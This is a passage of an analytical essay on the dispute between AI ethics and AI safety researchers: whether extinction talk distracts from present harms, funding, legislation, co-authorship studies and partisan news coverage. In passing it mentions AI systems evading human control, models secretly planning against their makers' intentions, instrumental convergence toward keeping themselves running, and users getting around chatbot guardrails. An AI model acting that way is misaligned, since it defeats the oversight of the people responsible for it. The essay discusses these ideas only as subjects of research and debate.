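Gebru and Torres attack the ideas behind the fear of extinction, but many AI ethics researchers object more to its effects. They argue that focusing on extinction takes attention and resources from harms that are already happening. A person can accept this distraction argument without any opinion about eugenics or utopias, and researchers can at least partly test it against evidence.

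### The pause letter and the reply

The argument reached a wide public through a dispute over *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated March 22, 2023. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. The letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to include all the key developers and be verifiable by outsiders, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't act quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules.

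The institute justified the pause by asking whether to let machines flood the world with propaganda, whether to automate even fulfilling jobs, whether to build minds that might replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilization. Only the last two questions concern catastrophe.

The letter also asked governments and developers for measures that would outlast the pause. They would create AI regulators, track the most capable systems and the largest pools of computing power, and label synthetic media. They would also set up audits, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to help society cope with economic and political disruption. Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) made the requests more specific. It proposed that companies complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of computing power,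 and that developers of general-purpose systems be strictly liable, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness.

The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", the paper over which Gebru had left Google. Within days, its listed authors objected in their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed that synthetic media needs labels and that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't make such decisions. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed the good recommendations, and blamed this on longtermism. They accused the institute of ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power.

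Gebru and colleagues asked governments for rules on transparency, accountability and labor. Companies would have to make clear when people are seeing synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They did not ask for a pause. They rejected the idea that AI's path is fixed and society can choose only the speed, and they wanted the people AI affects most to help choose the direction. Their examples included immigrants facing automated border surveillance, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers traumatized by filtering a model's output.

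They also objected to a footnote in which the institute listed eugenics among technologies with "potentially catastrophic effects" that society had paused. They said eugenics was a real harm that had never stopped.

The letter mentioned propaganda, jobs and liability, so their charge that it dealt with none of the ongoing harms goes too far. It did not mention discrimination, but the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called discrimination, damage to workers and environmental harm "deeply concerning" and said that present and future problems were "not mutually exclusive". The institute's policy brief in April used biased credit scoring and wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors as examples. The two sides asked governments for many of the same things and disagreed mainly about the pause itself and the reasons for it.

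Many people who signed the letter were not thinking of extinction either. For *Why They're Worried*, a study done for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories worried about misinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses, concentrated power and what some called AI colonialism. The sample is small and may not represent the tens of thousands who signed later, but it suggests that a warning about catastrophe can attract support from people with other concerns.

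### The argument step by step

The distraction argument has four premises:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes a large share of them.
3. Without that talk, the share would go to present harms.
4. AI companies gain from the exchange and therefore encourage it.

Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited, and an essay in Noema by Blake Richards and colleagues adds that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so a whole society can fix on one subject. But the total attention paid to AI can grow. Suppose a legislature holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms. Warnings of extinction make AI a bigger subject, and the next year it holds twenty hearings, eight of them about extinction. The share about present harms has fallen to 60 percent, but the number has risen from ten to twelve. An advocate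 who looks only at the share will wrongly conclude that the warnings drew attention away from present harms.

The distraction argument therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is hard to observe. If newspapers had not covered the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, they might have covered biased hiring software, or something unrelated to AI, such as an election.

The claim that companies gain from talk of extinction is the most political part of the argument. An essay in The Wire Science argues that the people who profit from AI lead the warnings about it because calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs them far less than fixing the harms they already cause. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and started his own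 AI company the same year. His foundation had been the largest listed donor in 2021 to the institute that published the letter, giving about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), seven philosophers and social scientists test the distraction argument. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. For each effect that critics attribute to extinction talk, the seven ask whether it exists, whether the talk causes it, and whether it draws anything away from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear of extinction. They also point out that tobacco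 and energy companies played down their products' dangers, whereas a company that tells the public its product might kill everyone is inviting regulation.

Companies can also gain from turning attention away from extinction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was among those who said that speculative predictions shouldn't crowd out current problems, and Meta had an interest in avoiding limits on powerful models. Bristow and colleagues note that corporations can exploit a story about uncontrollable AI whether or not it is true. The public can learn little about the danger from a company's motives for spreading a warning, and the warning could distract people even if no company wanted it to.

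### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best test of whether extinction talk changes public concern. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May one had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June one had 4,800 Americans.

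Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading differed in content but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in later experiments, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

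Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. But whatever they had read, people in the June experiment still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

The effects on concern about present harms were mixed. In February, people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of distraction. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, of which three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After a correction for this, the May result narrowly missed significance,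 and the larger June experiment found no drop.

The May result would fit the version of the distraction argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which warns that the public may come to accept present harms as the "inevitable price" of preventing an apocalypse. People could still believe that biased hiring software exists but think it trivial compared with the end of the world. The result gives this idea little support because a bigger experiment did not repeat it, but the idea deserves another test.

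The article's title is therefore stronger than its evidence, which shows no consistent distraction. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, says the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

Critics can reasonably reply that five headlines are a poor substitute for years of news coverage. By 2024 many people in the control group had probably already been influenced by reading about extinction. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers when rating them, and a person can rate two dangers eight out of ten but write to a legislator about only one. Nor can a comparison with people who read nothing measure what readers lose when an editor replaces an article about wrongful arrests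 with one about superintelligence.

Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance and is closer to the catastrophic-risk side, looked for real-world evidence of distraction in a 2023 review that Swoboda and colleagues rely on. He compared Google searches before and after the burst of extinction coverage that spring. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose, and searches for AI ethics researchers and organizations mostly held steady or grew. Several of these researchers also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

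Grunewald then estimated how searches for each topic changed with searches about extinction, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in extinction rose, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose and interest in copyright fell, each by a modest amount (about 0.3 standard deviations). Grunewald called the estimates weak evidence, since they are sound only if no other event affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when AI was constantly in the news.

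Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to crowd out many other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. Concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, catastrophic-risk advocates who want public support have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

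*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's findings count against the simple theory that talk of extinction distracts individuals, but leave open whether it diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The findings don't measure what happens inside foundations or legislatures, and lobbyists can change a bill without changing voters' opinions.

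### Research money

Grunewald also checked whether AI ethics organizations lost money after extinction became a popular subject, and found that their grants grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI and the public interest, and the Humanity AI coalition promised more in 2025.

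These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding, but they can't show how much the organizations would have received otherwise. The AI boom raised the budgets of nearly everyone who studied AI, and AI ethics may have received a smaller share of a larger total.

The donors' giving patterns are better evidence against a direct trade-off in funding. Coefficient Giving also supports global health and animal welfare, so if it stopped funding research on AI catastrophe, malaria charities would probably benefit before DAIR did. Ford and MacArthur have not moved their AI grants to the control problem.

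The two fields compete more directly for students, academic posts and jobs at technology companies. According to Bristow and colleagues, AI ethics researchers complain that the other side is better at recruiting college students and placing sympathetic people in influential positions. They also complain that companies have punished employees who raised concerns about algorithmic harm and now invest in alignment, or at least say they support it. The Future of Life Institute itself cited news that companies were cutting their ethics teams as a sign that they were neglecting safeguards.

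A company that closed a fairness team and spent the salaries on an alignment team would be making the exchange that the argument describes. A layoff alone doesn't prove that such an exchange took place, since companies also close teams to save money or avoid embarrassment. But distraction is more plausible in company budgets than in charitable grants, because one executive decides how to divide a company's budget.

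### Legislation

Talk of extinction in 2023 did not lead politicians to neglect present harms in their first major measures on AI. President Biden's executive order that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses along with the dangers of the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In California the next year, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues cite both cases to argue that politicians can deal with present harms while they debate future ones.

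Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the best example for those who say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle discrimination and misinformation. That division of work is reasonable if those bodies do their part, but a summit attracts heads of government and press coverage that a standards committee meeting does not.

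American state governments show little sign of being preoccupied with extinction. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analyzed all 18 reports that state AI committees had published. Of these, 61 percent mentioned discrimination, and none mentioned the danger that an AI might pursue its own goals. The committees wrote more about benefits than risks, and they tended to discuss risks in a cursory way. In these states, enthusiasm for AI is a more likely reason for neglecting present harms than fear of extinction is.

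The federal government has retreated from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025 under an administration that objects to the civil-rights theory itself. This would probably have happened even without any discussion of superintelligence.

Even so, a list of laws doesn't show which provisions nobody had time to write. Committees have small staffs and rely on a few outside experts, and a staff member who spends a month on rules for computing power can't spend it on rules for tenant screening. Some choices also put the two concerns in direct conflict. Swoboda and colleagues concede that a regulator worried about present harms might prioritize removing bias and toxic material from training data, which someone worried about loss of control might consider useless.

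Some measures address both present harms and the risk of extinction. An essay in TIME points out that independent audits have already uncovered bias in face recognition and could also catch a system that evades human control. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in asking for laws on both present and future harms. This was one of several alliances between the camps.

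Müller and Spielkamp, of the European advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, make a different version of this complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object that talk of AI as humanity's savior or destroyer leaves out who is responsible for it. If legislators picture AI as a creature with its own intentions, they may forget to ask which company built it and who should pay for the damage. Gebru and colleagues made the same point in 2023. The criticism works well against careless language but less well against the pause letter, which called for developers to be liable.

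### The charge of privilege

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The reasoning behind this charge is that a wealthy white engineer is unlikely to lose a job, a loan or his freedom to a biased program, so he fears the only kind of AI disaster that would reach him, which is one that reaches everybody.

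The demographic part of this argument is mostly accurate, as the surveys of effective altruists and rationalists showed. People tend to notice dangers that could affect them, as Buolamwini did with face detection, so a field with few Black members may well underrate the harm of a wrongful arrest.

But a person's comfort might explain why they overlook present harms, and it has no bearing on whether extinction is likely. Extinction would also kill the people whom biased software already harms, and they have even less influence over AI companies than the engineers do.

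The charge of distraction is stronger as an argument about who should decide. Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Gebru and colleagues wanted content moderators, immigrants and gig workers in the conversation too. Those people know what happens when a company releases a system first and deals with complaints later. That knowledge is relevant to both present harms and extinction risk, even if they know nothing about how to control advanced AI.

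### The opposite charge

Some catastrophic-risk advocates make a similar complaint about work on algorithmic bias, which they compare to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, Bristow and colleagues report. They also object that AI ethics researchers often answer them with words like "fearmongering" or "religion" instead of arguments. The forum post *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists the standard replies to the claim in its title: present harms affect some people while extinction would affect everyone, laws against present harms already exist, and preparing for a catastrophe takes longer.

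The point about existing laws has weakened since 2023 because federal agencies have stopped enforcing some of them. The point about numbers depends on probability. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that called for people to stop talking about doomsday. It applies a familiar principle of risk assessment, that a larger possible disaster needs a lower probability to deserve serious attention. The principle still requires some minimum probability, so people who think the chance of extinction is negligible can accept it and carry on with their work.

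*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that even if extinction is possible, governments should first address the risks from people using AI, because a reckless or malicious person with an AI could probably do whatever a rogue AI might do, and do it sooner. This is sensible for weapons and fraud, where the same precautions may help against both such people and rogue AI. It is less helpful for the risk that companies will build very capable systems before anyone finds a way to control them, because research on control has to start early.

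Those who accuse the AI ethics community of neglecting human survival assume that worries about AI compete for attention, a premise they reject when their opponents say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Many catastrophic-risk advocates said after Hoes and Gilardi's experiments that these worries reinforce each other. If so, attention to bias shouldn't draw attention away from extinction, but if the worries do compete, the distraction argument may be partly right.

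Grunewald thought that both sides should be arguing about how likely extinction is, rather than whether talking about it distracts from present harms. In a 2022 survey that the Future of Life Institute cites, nearly half of more than 700 AI experts gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, on the level of human extinction. On this view, a legislator who believes those estimates should spend a great deal of time on extinction even if other work suffers, while one who thinks they are badly wrong should spend almost none, even if it would take no attention away from present harms.

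## How separate the two research communities are, and why

The dispute over distraction assumes that AI safety and AI ethics researchers have little to do with each other. One way to check is to look at who writes papers together. If political differences keep the two groups apart, few papers should have authors from both. But a lack of joint papers wouldn't prove that politics is the reason, since people also choose co-authors by subject, training and employer.

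### Who writes papers with whom

In December 2025, Roytburg and Miller published the first large-scale study of these links. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, most of them on machine learning or language processing, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen titles and abstracts and remove papers mainly about something else. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

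Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as safety if all its matching keywords came from the safety list, as ethics if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise as mixed. About 45 percent of the papers were safety, about 45 percent were ethics, and 9.5 percent were mixed. They sorted authors the same way, using all of each author's papers. They then dropped authors with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written a paper together.

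The main measure here is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. Suppose a small network has ten links: six between safety authors, two between ethics authors and two between the camps. Homophily is 80 percent because eight of the ten links stay within a camp. Each camp's own figure is lower because a link between the camps counts against both camps but only once in the total. Safety authors take part in eight links, six of which (75 percent) stay within their camp. Ethics authors take part in four, two of which (50 percent) stay within theirs.

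In the real network, homophily was 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. Chance alone would produce a good deal of homophily. Of the authors in the network, 27 percent were purely safety and 22 percent purely ethics. If those authors had chosen one another at random, the expected share of links within a camp would have been

(27² + 22²) / (27 + 22)² ≈ 0.51,

or about half.

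The connections between the camps also run through few people. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of one safety author and one ethics author, and 88.1 percent of those chains ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. (The study's abstract attributes more than 85 percent of the bridging connections to 5 percent of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, homophily rose to 90.7 percent.

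### Problems with the 83 percent figure

Just over half of the authors in the network were mixed, meaning they had published on both safety and ethics. The three homophily figures fit together exactly if the links involve only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably either left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a camp. They more likely assigned them to camps, because comparing only the pure authors would have found no links between the two. Someone who has written only safety papers can't have shared a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. If the mixed authors were assigned to camps, many of the links supposedly within one camp involve people who publish on both subjects.

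The method also produces some of the homophily. When two people write a paper about fairness, the paper links them and makes both more likely to be labelled ethics researchers. Co-authors will tend to share a label even if they paid no attention to each other's field. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling removes this effect only from the shuffled networks, so the comparison doesn't correct for it. A fairer test would label each author by the papers written without the co-author in question.

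The labels record rather broad topics. The safety list includes "interpretability", "testing" and "AI robustness", so someone who studies why image classifiers fail on blurry photographs could count as a safety researcher without having thought about extinction. The ethics list includes "copyright" and "deepfakes". Neither list indicates a person's politics. The study also left out preprints and web forums, where many catastrophic-risk researchers publish.

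The dependence on a few well-connected people is hardly unique to this divide. A few prolific people hold most scientific networks together. With shuffled labels, the top 5 percent of authors still carried 86.4 percent of the chains, only 1.7 points less than in the real network. After Roytburg and Miller removed 100 authors, many chains remained, but the share passing through the top 1 percent was zero, as it was in the shuffled networks. Leclerc misreads this result in *Closing the Gap*, writing that connectivity between the communities falls to zero without the top 1 percent of authors.

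Distances in the network also suggest weaker separation. Within five steps from co-author to co-author, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled. The figure was 23.6 percent for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be that close to a given safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Much of the apparent separation between the two communities therefore reflects how loosely ethics researchers are connected to each other.

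A gap between the camps still exists, since the study found more links within them than chance would predict. But no one has measured the gap well enough to justify a figure as precise as 83 percent.

### How often papers mention the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares what researchers write rather than whom they write with. It covers 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

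By these scores, 95.4 percent of the papers were "disengaged", meaning they did little of either. Another 72 papers placed the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 did both well enough to count as "critical bridging", and 32 attacked the other field's outlook, 26 of them from the ethics collection. About 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never referred to the other field.

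Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't be used to tell whether anyone refused. A paper on how to train a robot arm safely will score low because discrimination is irrelevant to it. The scoring was also uncertain. On the 272 papers they checked by hand, they at first agreed with the model's scores only moderately, and agreement improved partly because they changed their own scores after reading the model's reasons. The figures suggest that open hostility is rare in published research, but they don't cover social media.

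### Political commitments

The political explanation is that AI ethics attracts people committed to social justice, AI safety attracts people more comfortable with markets and technology companies, and the two groups distrust each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found terms for injustice and racial disparity almost only in their collection of ethics papers. This fits the political explanation, but researchers who study discrimination would use those words whatever their politics.

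Nobody has yet given both groups the same political questionnaire. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers for *Studying People to Study AI* but did not collect detailed political views. Existing political surveys cover only one side. In AE Studio's sample, 55 percent of alignment researchers called themselves progressive, so a left-right division explains the gap between the communities poorly. A division within the left, such as between people who want the greatest total benefit and people who put the worst-off first, could explain it better, but a question about party or ideology wouldn't reveal it.

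### Funding

Leclerc argues that the research divide follows a funding divide, with technology fortunes on one side and progressive foundations on the other, and that the funding divide follows a political one. The link between funding and politics is doubtful, because Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor to safety research, is also one of the largest donors to Democrats.

The first step is more plausible. Suppose a researcher wants to examine a language model's internal workings to learn how it represents race. Leclerc says that this project would match neither the 21 research directions in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals nor the five areas that the Humanity AI coalition funds. The researcher would have a better chance of funding if they dropped half of the idea. Leclerc adds that criticism of the other camp also serves as a pitch to one's own donors, so donors can end up rewarding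 it even when everyone involved is sincere.

Leclerc argues from incentives and cites no record of rejected applications. Bo and colleagues' interviews provide a little evidence on each side. One researcher said that safety groups dominated a joint conference because they "have money and presence". Another, who reviews grant applications, saw funders starting to include research on AI's social effects. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since donors look for researchers who already share their concerns. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) counts financial interests among the causes of the divide but calls it simplistic to blame them alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding and politics out of their analysis, but they acknowledge that these may be the main reasons for the open attacks.

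### Training and methods

Bo and colleagues asked 93 researchers about working with other disciplines, and grouped them by method instead of by camp. The groups were technical researchers (32), social researchers who studied how AI and society affect each other (26), governance researchers (25) and researchers working on philosophical questions (10). The technical researchers collaborated outside their discipline significantly less than the social or governance researchers did. They also saw less advantage than the social researchers did in studying people through interviews or experiments instead of using computer tests. They were less sure than the social researchers of how to do such studies.

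Money and status also discourage researchers from studying people and social questions. One interviewee estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another had designed a $300,000 study of people using AI but gave it up after losing a grant. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared about benchmark scores planned to "shoehorn in" social questions. A woman in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research".

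The disciplines largely agreed about the risks. Bo and colleagues asked researchers to rate four scenarios, and every discipline considered human extinction and biased decisions more serious than the other two. Different priorities are therefore unlikely to explain the lack of collaboration in this sample. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly among people who had attended a conference for both fields, which researchers who scorn the other side's concerns presumably avoided.

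Catastrophic-risk researchers are also cut off from computer scientists who have no political quarrel with them. Transformer describes a 2023 post in which David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding the main machine-learning conferences. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and that they were too busy. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers from the safety world rediscover existing methods. People this isolated from their nearest technical colleagues would seldom meet an ethics researcher even if everyone had the same politics. However, Roytburg and Miller's network mostly leaves out these safety researchers, because it includes only people who publish at such conferences.

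Leclerc also argues that safety researchers often work inside AI companies and can examine a model's internals, while ethics researchers mostly see only its outputs. This difference in access exists for the most advanced commercial models, but Leclerc goes too far in crediting the safety side with every tool for looking inside a model. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite ethics papers that use such tools to find out how bias enters a system's internal representations.

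### Beliefs about how capable AI will become

People who expect AI to remain a tool have little reason to study how it might escape control. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone's *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) argues that the contrast between "near-term" and "long-term" researchers mixes several disagreements, including when a problem will arise, how capable AI must be to cause it and how severe it would be. Someone who expects very capable AI soon but worries most about inequality fits neither label neatly, and researchers who rely on the labels misunderstand one another.

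Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students about their beliefs about AI risk. Their answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an agent that people may be unable to control. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

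| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning approaches can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

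These differences are large, although even the academics and industry staff mostly agreed with the last statement. Field suspects that much of the skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. About 63 percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some intermediate goals, such as keeping themselves running.

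But the correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that belief. Worrying about AI could also lead people to learn the term, since those who already worry are more likely to read about it. Field randomly assigned respondents a short text to read, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions barely changed.

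Field's sample has two serious limits. Only 9.3 percent of respondents, or about ten people, were safety researchers, and most of them came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. The sample also had no separate group of ethics researchers, so the gap it shows is between safety researchers and other AI experts. Ethics researchers may resemble the academics in the table, which is a reasonable guess given the doubts about larger models in "Stochastic Parrots". AI has improved greatly since the survey. If disbelief in powerful AI were the main thing keeping the fields apart, they should now be moving closer together, and repeating the co-authorship study could test that.

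The four explanations are hard to separate because they tend to apply to the same people. A student who expects AGI soon may join a safety training program, take a grant from its donors, learn its methods and write papers with the people she meets there. Finding out which factor matters most would require surveying the researchers in a network like Roytburg and Miller's about all four and seeing which best predicts their choice of co-authors. So far, the evidence is most direct for differences in training and methods, and least direct for differences in politics.

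### Shared problems and joint work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks and remedies they discuss, and found that the two fields often work on the same problem for different reasons. Researchers in both want to understand how a model reaches its answers, but an ethics researcher may want to tell a rejected loan applicant what to change, while a safety researcher may want to catch a model planning something its makers didn't intend. Researchers in both fields also complain that popular benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, and study how to find out what people value and build it into a system.

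The two communities overlap most directly in work on teaching values to AI. About 31 percent of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of the disengaged ones. A typical paper takes a training technique from safety research and examines whose values the system should learn. The communities rarely overlap on engineering topics. About a fifth of disengaged papers dealt with making systems robust against errors and attacks, while none of the bridging papers did.

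Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest five subjects for joint research:

- what tests of AI systems can prove
- how one safeguard can undermine another
- who should have access to freely downloadable models
- how many AI systems behave together
- how public oversight could restrain competition between developers

Methods for reducing toxic language have turned out to bias some models against marginalized groups. If safety and ethics teams work separately, a safety team might count such a method as a success while an ethics team counts it as a new harm, and neither would see the whole problem.

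An older proposal would let the two sides work together without first settling their differences. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarizes a paper by Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas that borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same measure for different reasons. One researcher could support mandatory testing of AI models to catch discrimination and another to catch deception, without agreeing on which matters more.

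The main institution for joint work is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which holds an annual conference and publishes its own proceedings. Roytburg and Miller published their study there in July 2026. They welcome the association but note that even its call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks. Some of the researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed valued the 2026 conference but thought it still belonged more to safety than to ethics. One said the attempts to bring the two together "didn't quite work this year".

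## How voters, officials and news outlets divide over AI risks

Supporters of both parties see similar dangers in AI, and they disagree more about what government should do and whom to trust. If the public divided the way commentators divide the two communities, Democrats would worry about biased AI and Republicans, if they worried at all, would worry about catastrophe. Surveys of officials and voters mostly don't show this split, though American news coverage partly does.

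### News coverage

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 7,893 articles about AI that 69 American outlets published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to place each outlet in one of five political groups from left to right. A language model summarized the harms each article mentioned and sorted them into seven categories. Its categories mostly matched those the researchers had assigned by hand to 300 harms.

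Right-leaning outlets were the most likely to cover discrimination and toxic content, which came up in 36.1 percent of their articles and 24.9 percent of those in left-leaning outlets. They also wrote more often about deliberate misuse of AI (43.1 percent against 36.2) and less often about economic and environmental harm (25.7 percent against 36.7).

The researchers checked each category with a chi-square test, which compares the number of articles each group published on a subject with the number expected if political leaning made no difference. With five groups, chance alone produces a result of about 4 on average, and one above 9.5 only one time in twenty. The result was 116.5 for discrimination and 84.9 for misuse. It was 16.6 for failures of AI systems, the category that covers extinction, so political leaning was less strongly connected with how often outlets wrote about that category.

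The test treats every article as independent, although one editor may commission dozens on a favorite theme. Only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets, so a few editors could have strongly affected that group's figures.

Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets also disagree about whom AI discriminates against, which the totals don't show. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of color, and on the arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when face-recognition software flagged her as a carjacking suspect. Right-leaning outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of color, that ChatGPT's answers might favor the left, and that moderation software flagged insults to women more readily than the same insults to men.

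The examples about failures of AI systems fit the stereotype better. Right-leaning outlets warned that AI might "annihilate humankind" or escape control. Left-leaning outlets said that ChatGPT has no moral compass and that users can easily get around its guardrails. But Allaham and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and did not count how many articles in each group discussed extinction. A few left-leaning articles also raised a catastrophic risk from misuse, that AI might advise terrorists on biological weapons.

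The sample leaves out most outlets that charge readers. The researchers could collect the text of only 17.5 percent of the articles they found across the six countries in the full study, partly because of paywalls. An outlet's coverage is also an uncertain guide to what its readers believe.

### Local officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. About 57 percent were Republicans and 36 percent Democrats.

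Officials rated possible federal policies from −2 (strongly disagree that the policy would help the country) to +2 (strongly agree). The researchers numbered Democrats 0, independents 1 and Republicans 2, and estimated how much ratings changed with each step among officials of the same age, sex, race and education in similar places. Ratings for auditing hiring software for bias fell by 0.386 points per step, or about 0.77 points over the two steps from Democrat to Republican. That is roughly three quarters of the distance from "neutral" to "somewhat agree". Ratings for rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair fell by 0.307 points per step, a gap of about 0.61 points between Democrats and Republicans.

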